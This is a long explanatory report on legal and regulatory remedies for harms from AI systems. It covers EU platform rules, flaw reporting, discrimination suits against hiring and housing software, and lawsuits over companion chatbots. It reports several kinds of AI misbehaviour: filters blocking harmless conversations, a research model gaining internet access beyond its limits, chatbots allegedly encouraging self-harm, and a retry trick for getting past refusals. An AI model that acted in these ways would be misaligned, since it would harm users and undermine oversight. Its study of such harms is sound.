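Other DSA duties concern how a whole service works. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first chatbot under the Act's strictest rules. BNN Bloomberg reported in *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) that the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU and that OpenAI has four months to comply, so the new duties apply from the end of December 2026.

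OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's "systemic" risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and fundamental rights. The DSA lists testing and adapting algorithms as one way to reduce them, so the designation is more promising than notice and action for people who want the model changed. If ChatGPT made the same false claims about the organiser's community to thousands of people, OpenAI might have to treat them as a risk to fundamental rights and address the cause.

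Lena-Maria Boswald of the German think tank Interface notes that OpenAI already has to manage risks under the AI Act, but the Digital Services Act (DSA) could widen the scope of that duty. Under the DSA, the European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, and in 2025 it fined X €120 million for other breaches of the DSA.

The designation helps less with individual complaints. The DSA's notice-and-action rules apply to hosting services, and its rules on appeals and dispute bodies apply to online platforms. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, so the designation does not seem to trigger any of these procedures. Someone ChatGPT defames can send evidence to the Commission or to researchers, but can't demand a decision from OpenAI under these rules.

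The public may also wait a long time to see results. The first very large platforms, designated in April 2023, published their risk assessments and audits in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish its own in spring 2028.

### Reports to the developer

The organiser cannot report the claim through the feedback button under a chatbot's answer, because she did not take part in the conversations about her. She also has no contract with the developer, which may not know that its model produced the claim.

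People who are not customers have to rely mostly on privacy and legal forms. EU data protection law requires OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI to handle requests from people in the EU to correct their personal data, whether or not they use the product. By 2025 OpenAI warned in its European privacy policy that it could not always correct a model, and instead offered a form for removing a person's information from ChatGPT's output. Meta had a form for concerns about personal information in its AI's answers, and Google's form for legal complaints covered its chatbot Gemini. These forms might help the organiser with her invented conviction, but they do not suit a complaint about insults to a whole community.

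Developers that follow the EU's code of practice have promised to let outsiders report serious incidents to them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this promise, and Meta refused to sign.

There is little evidence about what developers do with ordinary complaints. Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025 for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026). The few who had tried to report harmful experiences described deflection, blame or silence.

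One participant had filed a complaint against OpenAI under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the US law against disability discrimination. ChatGPT had switched the participant to a safety system, marked with a blue badge, that replied in a noticeably different tone. They felt stigmatised "just for having a feeling". More than a month after the complaint, OpenAI had not replied.

Others had similar trouble with smaller companies. A moderator for the companion app Replika answered one user with a "wall of legalese" and suggested that the user had probably tried to get round the app's restrictions. Another participant said that a lead developer told people on a user forum that they must have prompted the behaviour themselves. The participant also said that the company deleted critical posts and blocked people who asked questions. A company that assumes users caused the problem would learn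 little about its model from their complaints.

The study can't show how common these experiences are, because Eom and colleagues recruited through Reddit groups about AI companions and their participants were unusually engaged and articulate. They did not set out to verify what participants told them, and the companies might describe the same events differently. OpenAI may have answered the disability complaint after the interview. Still, a month without even an acknowledgement is a poor result for a formal legal complaint, and someone who is not a customer has no obvious reason to expect better.

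The interviews also show why deleting an output is not enough. One user's companion on the app Nomi.AI began producing unwanted sexual content. The user tried support and tricks from online forums, then gave up and deleted the companion, which did not change the model for anyone else. Another participant found that pressing the retry button four or five times would often get a chatbot to comply with a request it had refused. A developer that tests a complaint once and gets a harmless answer could therefore wrongly conclude that the problem is fixed.

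Developers can change their products quickly when they want to, as OpenAI did in August 2025 when it suddenly replaced a model. Participants who were used to that model were still upset. Changes can also harm people. Some users complained that filters interrupted harmless conversations, including one about female sexual health. If the social network responded to the organiser by blocking every question about her community, its members could no longer use the chatbot to find a local charity. The network should therefore test a fix with the people it is meant to protect.

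### Standard reports of flaws

Software companies have a more developed way of handling reports from outsiders. Someone who finds a security flaw can usually send the company a technical report, and many companies run "bug bounty" programmes that pay for useful ones. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) call on AI developers to offer independent researchers something similar.

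The full proposal, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 authors, including Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database. It recommends standard report forms that let developers quickly sort urgent flaws from minor ones. Developers would also accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who look for them in good faith. This promise, called a safe harbour, matters because a company's terms of service may forbid the tests that reveal a problem.

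A workshop version of the proposal also recommends coordination centres for flaws that affect many developers. A "jailbreak", meaning a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, often works on several companies' models. A centre could alert all the companies, so the researcher who found it wouldn't have to contact each one.

Coordination would help in the imaginary case too. A centre could pass the organiser's report to the developer and warn the other businesses that license the model. One screenshot would not be enough to make the report useful, so she could have a researcher ask the chatbot the same questions many times, record the date and product version, and count how often it makes false claims about her community and about others. The developer could repeat the test after a fix.

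Developers have adopted parts of this approach, mainly for security and the most dangerous misuse. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many requests in high-risk areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Google set up a separate bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025, but excluded jailbreaks and problems with the content of answers, which it told people to report through each product's feedback function.

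Google had a reasonable argument for this. Engineers can usually close a specific security hole, while fixing a pattern of bad answers takes data from many conversations and perhaps new training. Paying for every offensive answer would also attract many trivial reports. But a feedback button collects single answers, and the organiser's complaint is about a pattern across many conversations with different people. The standard form would let her report that pattern, although the proposal would not oblige a developer to fix it.

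## What the civil rights enforcement record shows

Discrimination law lets some harmed people ask a court to order a developer to change its system. It covers decisions about jobs, housing, credit and some other services, so it is much more useful to a rejected job applicant than to someone a chatbot has insulted. Cases in the United States have already changed a tenant-screening score sold by SafeRent and the software that decides who sees housing adverts on Facebook. Both cases took years and relied at least partly on a legal theory that the federal government abandoned in 2025.

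### From a charge to a court

Suppose that the member of the organiser's community whom an employer rejected, after an AI tool gave her a low score, lives in the United States. Under most federal job discrimination laws she cannot go straight to court. She first has to file a "charge" with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces them, within 180 days of the rejection, or 300 days where a state or local agency enforces a similar law. The EEOC's *What You Can Expect After You File a Charge* describes what follows:

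1. The EEOC notifies the employer within 10 days.
2. It may offer mediation, which usually takes less than three months.
3. If mediation fails or does not take place, the EEOC asks the employer for a written answer and investigates, which takes about 10 months on average. It can issue a subpoena if the employer refuses to cooperate.
4. If it decides that the employer may have broken the law, it tries to negotiate a settlement, a stage known as conciliation.
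5. If that fails, government lawyers decide whether to sue. If they decline, or if the investigation was inconclusive, the applicant receives a notice of her right to sue and has 90 days to use it.

She can leave this process early. For race, sex or disability claims, she can generally ask for the notice after 180 days. For an age claim, she can sue 60 days after filing, without any notice. Courts generally allow a later lawsuit only against the parties named in the charge, so she should name the tool's developer as well as the employer, though that is hard if she doesn't know who made the tool.

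According to the EEOC's *FY 2027 Agency Performance Plan and FY 2025 Agency Performance Report* (2026), the agency received 88,201 charges in the year to September 2025 and resolved 90,743, including those it dismissed, which left 49,807 pending. Without going to court, it obtained $528 million for 13,351 people outside the federal government, or about $40,000 each. Mediation succeeded 70% of the time and conciliation 34.5%. The agency resolved only 444 systemic investigations, which examine a policy or practice that affects many people. An applicant needs this kind of investigation if she wants the EEOC to examine a hiring tool and not only her own rejection.

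Housing complaints go to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) or to a state agency that HUD has approved. A tenant has one year to complain. HUD is supposed to finish investigating within 100 days unless that is impracticable, and it often takes longer. It tries conciliation during the investigation. If it finds reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred, the case goes to an administrative judge, or to a federal court if either side prefers. A tenant can also sue within two years without complaining to HUD.

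### Disparate impact in numbers

A rejected applicant can rarely prove that anyone meant to discriminate against her. Under the disparate impact doctrine, she can instead rely on a rule's unequal effect on a protected group.

| | Majority group | Organiser's community |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Passed to interview | 100 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

The community's rate is 0.6 of the majority's (30 divided by 50). Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. This is only a rule of thumb, and courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Chance almost certainly doesn't explain this one, since a gap this large would appear by luck less than once in 10,000 times. But if one employer had ten applicants from each group and interviewed five from the majority and three from the community,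 the ratio would still be 0.6, and chance could easily explain it.

Many employers have numbers that small, so a bias may show up only in data pooled from all of a tool's customers, which is one reason to sue the developer.

A statistical gap is not enough to win a case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) sets out three things a plaintiff has to show: a significant disparity, the specific practice behind it, and a causal link between them. In a race or sex case, the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. The defence is easier in an age case, where the employer needs to show only a reasonable factor other than age.

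### When the developer is liable

Federal employment law applies to employers, employment agencies and employers' agents, so a software company can argue that it is none of these. In a brief supporting the job applicant Derek Mobley against the software company Workday, the EEOC (2024) argued that Workday could plausibly be an employment agency, an agent of the employers who use its software, or an "indirect employer". Mobley argues that Workday is an indirect employer because it controls access to jobs.

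Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory in July 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that an employer can't escape liability by handing a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, to someone else. The company that takes on the function can therefore also be liable, whether it uses people or software. She rejected the employment agency theory because such agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday did so.

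Her best argument was a hypothetical in which a software company secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know about the design. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the design to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the developer could not be liable as an agent, it seems nobody would be liable.

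The ruling is limited to software that allegedly takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, which Lin distinguished from software that applies an employer's own criteria by rote. If a hiring tool runs on a licensed general-purpose model, the employer has delegated screening to the tool's maker, and an applicant suing the model's developer would also have to argue that the tool's maker delegated it again. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

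The Fair Housing Act is easier to apply to a developer than federal credit law is, because it forbids making a home unavailable for discriminatory reasons and does not limit that ban to landlords. Federal credit law applies to those who take part in credit decisions, so a company that only supplies the software can more easily argue that it is not covered.

### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. One application was for a role whose requirements matched the contract job he was already doing at Hewlett Packard. He submitted another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

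The earliest dates in the table come from the law firm Winston Cooks' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Most of the later dates come from *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

| Date | Event | Years since the first charge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June 2021 | Mobley files a charge with the EEOC | 0 |
| 22 November 2022 | The EEOC dismisses it and issues a right-to-sue notice | 1.5 |
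| 21 February 2023 | He sues Workday | 1.7 |
| 19 January 2024 | The court dismisses his complaint but lets him amend it | 2.6 |
| 12 July 2024 | "Agent" ruling | 3.1 |
| 16 May 2025 | Preliminary certification of the age claim as a collective action | 4.0 |
| 2 December 2025 | The court approves a plan for notifying applicants | 4.5 |
| 10 November 2026 | Workday asks the court to break up the collective | 5.4 |
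| 9 March 2027 | Hearing due on whether the group claims can continue | 5.8 |

The July 2024 ruling dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed. Judge Lin found it plausible that the software was rejecting Mobley for something other than his qualifications, given the number and timing of the rejections and his allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data.

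People have to opt in to a collective action. The 2025 certification allowed Mobley to notify applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020. Lin found that they shared one central question: whether Workday's AI recommendations have a disparate impact on people over 40. Workday warned that the group might contain "hundreds of millions" of people. She answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case. In July 2025 she extended the collective to applicants whom HiredScore had scored or screened, despite Workday's argument that HiredScore was a separate product it had acquired later. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), a press release from Mobley's lawyers, Wiggins Childs and Winston Cooks.

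Workday next argued that federal age law protects employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin rejected it on 6 March 2026, partly because she found the EEOC's long-standing interpretation persuasive (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. An appeals court could still overturn her ruling later, which would defeat the age claim after years of work.

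Her order of 22 June 2026 may matter more to other developers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. That law makes an agent directly liable for its own conduct, even if nobody proves a case against the employer. Applicants in other states can also rely on it, and many AI developers are based in California.

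More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. The plaintiffs also want the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's response. The company calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. It argues that, for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them, since each of its more than 11,500 customers chooses which features to switch on. It adds that applicants described the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not enabled any of the challenged features as from the 112 that had.

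That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the applicants' accounts are not a random sample and most people who apply for hundreds of jobs are rejected or ignored by nearly every employer. Workday's point about individual employers is stronger, because a tool that was switched off can't have harmed anyone. The applicants' evidence is also incomplete. Their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained from Workday does not record it. Workday told HR Dive that its AI tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. But a résumé usually gives a graduation year, from which software can infer age even when it isn't labelled. Without age data, it is hard to check whether that happened.

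Nobody has yet established that Workday's tools discriminate, and the court has not ordered the company to change them. The complaint seeks money and an order reforming Workday's screening products so that applicants can compete fairly.

### What SafeRent and Meta had to change

Mary Louis, a Black woman, applied for a flat in Massachusetts in 2021 with a housing voucher that would have covered most of her rent. The landlord's agent turned her down because of her SafeRent score. In May 2022 she and another applicant sued, alleging that the score penalised Black and Hispanic voucher holders because it relied on credit history and did not account for the public money that would pay most of their rent. SafeRent argued that housing law did not apply to it because landlords made the decisions. The judge disagreed in July 2023 and let the main claims go ahead.

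The court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million in November 2024, two and a half years after the suit began. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. For five years, it may not give landlords anywhere in the country a score for applicants with vouchers, or recommend accepting or declining them, unless an independent body has validated the score for fairness. Landlords can still see the underlying records and make their own decision.

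The SafeRent settlement paid the people who complained and also protected voucher holders who had never heard of the lawsuit. But it did not require SafeRent to retrain its model for anyone else, so a Black tenant with little credit history and no voucher could receive the same score as before.

The Meta settlement changed the software more deeply. HUD opened its case in August 2018 and brought charges in March 2019, and the Justice Department sued and settled in June 2022. The government objected to a tool called Special Ad Audience, which let advertisers find people who resembled their existing customers. It also objected to how Meta's software then chose which eligible users would see an advert. That choice depended partly on characteristics related to race and sex, so a landlord who asked for a mixed audience could still reach a mostly white one.

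Meta paid $115,054, the most the law allowed and a trivial sum for the company. It also stopped offering Special Ad Audience for housing adverts and built what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which works in a loop:

1. Meta shows a housing advert to some of the people who are eligible to see it.
2. The system measures the sex and estimated race of that audience as a whole.
3. It compares the result with everyone who was eligible.
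4. It changes how strongly the advert competes for space in different users' feeds, so that later viewers bring the two groups closer together.

If women make up half of the eligible users but 70% of the viewers, the variance is 20 percentage points. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the variance by sex to 10 points or less for 91.7% of housing adverts, and the variance by estimated race to the same level for 81%. An outside reviewer checked its compliance, and the court's supervision was due to run until June 2026. Meta also extended the system to US job and credit adverts.

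The settlement came closer than any other remedy in these cases to repairing the model's behaviour, because it set a measurable target and had somebody outside the company check the results. But it came nearly four years after HUD's first complaint, and the final targets didn't apply for another 18 months.

### The federal withdrawal from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had already taken down its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of AI hiring tools. It closed its pending disparate impact charges at the end of September 2025, according to press accounts of an internal memo. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact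 in federally funded programmes.

Critics of disparate impact argue that the theory causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent, because an employer that can be sued over a racial gap in hiring has a reason to hire by race until the gap closes. They also argue that groups can differ in their results for reasons unrelated to the employer, and that civil rights law promises equal treatment to individuals rather than equal outcomes to groups. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, makes the broader case in the agency's performance report, criticising efforts to promote "equity" in outcomes at the expense of equal opportunity, though she does not discuss disparate impact by name there.

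Defenders of disparate impact reply that this is a decision for Congress, which wrote the theory into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991. The Supreme Court recognised the theory in employment in 1971 and in housing in 2015. Defenders add that a gap in outcomes between groups does not by itself make an employer liable, because the employer can show that the practice is necessary. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that AARP, which campaigns for older Americans, has defended the theory in Mobley's case.

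Software strengthens the case for prohibiting unintentional discrimination. A model has no intentions to prove, and its developer may not know what it has learned from past hiring decisions. If only deliberate discrimination counted, a tool that rejected nearly every applicant over 50 could be lawful as long as nobody had checked its results by age. A developer can also reduce disparities without a quota, by testing many versions of a model and choosing one that predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

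The supporters' worry still has a legal basis. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven had discriminated against white firefighters by throwing out a promotion test because too few Black candidates had passed. A developer that raised one group's scores to equalise the results could face a similar claim. The SafeRent remedy avoided this problem because it depended on whether an applicant had a voucher, not on race.

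The order doesn't repeal any statute, and private lawsuits can continue. But the withdrawal removes the agency best able to investigate. A rejected applicant can't subpoena a developer before she sues, and few applicants can pay for a statistical expert. Mobley's case also depended on federal help he probably wouldn't get today. The EEOC supported him in 2024, and Lin relied on its interpretation of the age law in 2026. If the EEOC reversed that interpretation, Workday would have a better argument on appeal.

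### What the states still enforce

California offers the clearest route to a claim against a developer. Its employment rules on automated decisions, which took effect on 1 October 2025, treat a company as an employer's agent if it performs a traditional employer function such as screening, even if it uses software to do so. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and a court can consider whether a company tested its system for bias and what it did about the results. A person has three years to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department and can ask for an immediate right-to-sue notice to avoid a wait like Mobley's, which lasted a year and a half.

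Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also may not use postcodes as a stand-in for race, and must tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The law applies to employers, so it puts pressure on developers mainly through their customers. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

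Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The state delayed the Act repeatedly, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the replacement, SB 26-189, drops this duty. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

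Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. Someone who gets a bad result can have it explained, correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). The explanation is due within 30 days, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation (the security firm Bright Defense, *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, 2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and a contract can't make one company pay for another's violations (Mondaq, *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*).

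This may help an individual rejected applicant more than the old law did, and more than Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives her an explanation but no review. But communities are worse off, because a human reviewer can reverse one decision while the tool keeps making the same mistake, and the developer no longer has a specific duty to look for the pattern. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies.

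A rule also needs an agency that looks for violations. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to have hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results. The city's consumer agency reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to the state comptroller's December 2025 audit.

### Equality bodies in Europe

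EU law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination", and no EU institution has abandoned the concept. Every member state has an equality body, a public institution that helps people who have suffered discrimination. Two directives adopted in 2024 set minimum standards for these bodies, and countries had until 19 June 2026 to comply. The bodies must be independent, have adequate resources, take complaints free of charge and be able to hold inquiries. They must also have some right to take part in court proceedings, whether on behalf of victims, in support of them or in their own name. But each country can decide whether its body issues binding decisions or only opinions.

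The rights to documentation and technical tests under the AI Act's amended Article 77 should give these bodies better evidence. An equality body could ask how a tool scores people before anyone goes to court, which addresses the problem Mobley's lawyers have had. For now the power is mostly theoretical, because providers of high-risk hiring tools do not have to produce the documentation until December 2027, and an equality body that asks for it today may find that none exists.

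Two cases against Meta show what equality bodies can do. The campaign group Global Witness placed adverts for real jobs on Facebook and asked only that adults in a given country see them. In the Netherlands, more than nine in ten people who saw an advert for a receptionist were women. Global Witness and women's rights groups complained to the Dutch and French equality bodies in June 2023.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex. Meta had not shown that its software avoided the discrimination the figures suggested, and the institute held that it should monitor and adjust its system. In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights also found indirect discrimination and gave Meta three months to report what it would do. Meta disputed the French finding.

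The complainants got findings against the developer, Meta, 20 and 28 months after they filed, but neither decision is binding. They did not need to produce a rejected applicant or see Meta's code. Meta had already built a system to reduce this kind of gap in the US, under court supervision, so it could hardly argue that a fix was technically impossible. There is no public sign that it has introduced the system in Europe.

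### Whether demeaning chatbot speech is discrimination

In the imaginary case, the organiser has few grounds for a complaint under US civil rights law. The chatbot's false claim that she has a conviction harms her reputation, which other areas of law protect, but the chatbot did not refuse her a job, a home or a loan. Federal law on equal access to businesses open to the public covers places such as hotels and restaurants, and courts have been reluctant to extend it to online services.

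The answer changes in settings that the law does cover. If an employer gives its staff the chatbot and it repeatedly generates claims that the organiser's people are criminals, a colleague from her community might have a hostile workplace claim against the employer. If a landlord uses it to answer enquiries and its reply to her states a preference for other kinds of tenant, that reply can itself violate the Fair Housing Act. In both examples the deployer is easier to pursue than the developer, who could probably fix the problem for that customer with a filter.

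European law goes a little further. The EU's directive on racial equality covers services available to the public and treats harassment as discrimination. It defines harassment as unwanted conduct, related to racial or ethnic origin, that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity and creating a hostile or degrading environment. A member of the community who used the chatbot and repeatedly received insults about her ethnicity could argue that this was harassment, and she would not have to prove that anyone intended it. The organiser has a weaker argument because she never used the service. A group defined by religion alone could not use this directive. No equality body appears to have decided such a case, and one might well find that a few bad answers do not amount to an "environment".

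The community has a much better case if a hiring tool runs on the same model. A model that associates the group with crime in chat may also score their job applications lower, which would be ordinary employment discrimination. A researcher could test for this by giving the tool pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. The organiser's screenshots would give a lawyer or an equality body a good reason to run the test, though they would not prove that the tool discriminates.

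## What consumer, privacy and injury claims have achieved

When neither the AI Act nor discrimination law covers a harm, people can turn to older laws on unfair business practices, dangerous products, personal data and defamation. Companies have changed their chatbots in response to claims under these laws, sometimes on the day they were sued. But courts and regulators ordered very few of those changes, so the companies can usually undo them.

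### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Anyone can report a company to the FTC online for free, whether or not they are its customer. The FTC adds complaints to a database that law enforcement agencies search for patterns, but it doesn't resolve them individually. The complainant has no right to a decision and cannot sue under the FTC Act herself. Investigations are normally confidential, so she may never learn whether her complaint led to one.

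When the FTC does act, it can order a company to delete its models. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum settled charges that it had misled users about facial recognition, and had to delete the models it had built with their photos. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, more often in Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid had to stop using such systems for five years and delete any algorithms built from the images. But Rite Aid was the deployer, and the order did not stop its suppliers from selling the same software to other shops.

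The FTC has since become more cautious about regulating AI. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. In September 2025 it had ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the company behind Character.AI, to explain how they assess the safety of companion chatbots, but this was for a study and did not require them to change anything.

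### Suits by state attorneys general

State attorneys general also take complaints from anyone, and they have been more willing to sue. They can ask a court for penalties and for an order covering a whole product. The complainant doesn't control the case, and penalties usually go to the state.

Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI and its founders in January 2026, according to *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Several other states had opened investigations after a family's wrongful death suit, according to *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Those states negotiated with the company over safety terms but did not reach an agreement.

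Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the suits against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and harmed children. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

No court has yet ordered OpenAI to change anything in these cases. In September Florida asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models around the time of the motion, but the pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access, and it ended on 1 October. The eight states want a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with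 human values. Such an order would do little for someone harmed by the answers ChatGPT already gives.

### The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop the companies from developing the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and that no defendant had responded by the next day.

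The nonprofits' most immediate problem is standing, meaning the right to bring the case. Since 2004, a private party has been able to sue under this law only if it lost money or property because of the unfair practice, so a well-founded fear of catastrophe isn't enough. The nonprofits also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, but a private party can generally sue over one only if it suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else.

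The nonprofits may still have an argument that they can sue. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent time countering an Aetna policy. Time spent on the lawsuit itself did not count. The nonprofits would need to show that they similarly diverted staff because of the practices they want to stop. An attorney general bringing the same case would not have to show any loss.

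The Aetna ruling may be more useful to the charities in the imaginary case than to groups worried about human extinction. If the chatbot called a charity a front for fraud and its staff then spent weeks reassuring donors, the charity has a fairly concrete loss. It would still have to prove that the social network's conduct was unlawful, unfair or deceptive.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Injury claims belong to the injured person or, after a death, to the family or estate. US lawyers often take these cases for a share of any compensation, so a family doesn't need much money to start.

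Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the app was defectively designed and that the company had failed to warn of its dangers.

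| Date | Event | Months since filing |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues; the company announces new safety measures the same day | 0 |
| December 2024 | The company introduces a separate model for teenagers | 2 |
| 21 May 2025 | The court lets most of her claims proceed | 7 |
| 25 November 2025 | Deadline the company set for ending open-ended chat for under-18s | 13 |
| 7 January 2026 | The parties tell the court that they have agreed to settle | 14 |
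| 12 October 2026 | The company files for bankruptcy | 24 |

The company's main defence was free speech. It argued that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive speech as well as the right to speak, and that conversations with a chatbot are speech, like the dialogue in a film or video game. Courts had dismissed earlier suits that blamed films, songs and games for suicides and violence, so the company argued that the court should dismiss this one too.

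Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She didn't rule that the output was unprotected, and could have returned to the question later.

She also allowed the product liability claims so far as they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction helped Garcia but would hurt the organiser's community, which complains mostly about what the chatbot said. Conway let the claims against Google proceed as well, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. A similar theory could help someone sue a model's developer when another company runs the chatbot.

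No appeals court reviewed the ruling, because the case settled. The company agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in early 2026, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included changes to the product.

### Changes that no court ordered

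The court in Garcia's case never ordered the company to change its service, but the company added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, trained a separate model for teenagers and then stopped teenagers from having open-ended chats. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company calling its restrictions on teenagers "extraordinary steps".

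The lawsuit was probably a major reason for the pop-ups, which the company announced the day Garcia sued. Its role in ending open-ended chat is harder to judge, because by then other families had sued, regulators were asking questions and senators had proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

OpenAI also reacted quickly to a lawsuit. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It launched parental controls about a month later. In court it denied responsibility and argued that Raine had misused the product.

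Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, some from adults who said that ChatGPT had reinforced their delusions. None of the families' cases appears to have reached a verdict. The Raines are seeking damages and an order that would require OpenAI to check users' ages, automatically end conversations about self-harm methods, and undergo independent audits. If they win, the court will have to decide whether to dictate how a developer's chatbot behaves. A settlement would probably leave that undecided again.

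### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs and potential liabilities from litigation. The lawsuits are unlikely to have been the main cause, because the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025 and its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

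Under US bankruptcy law, the filing automatically halts private lawsuits against the company, though states can generally continue enforcement cases such as Kentucky's. A family that was suing has to file a claim with the bankruptcy court by a deadline, then wait with other unsecured creditors until secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy have been paid. A family still owed money under one of the five settlements would probably have to wait too.

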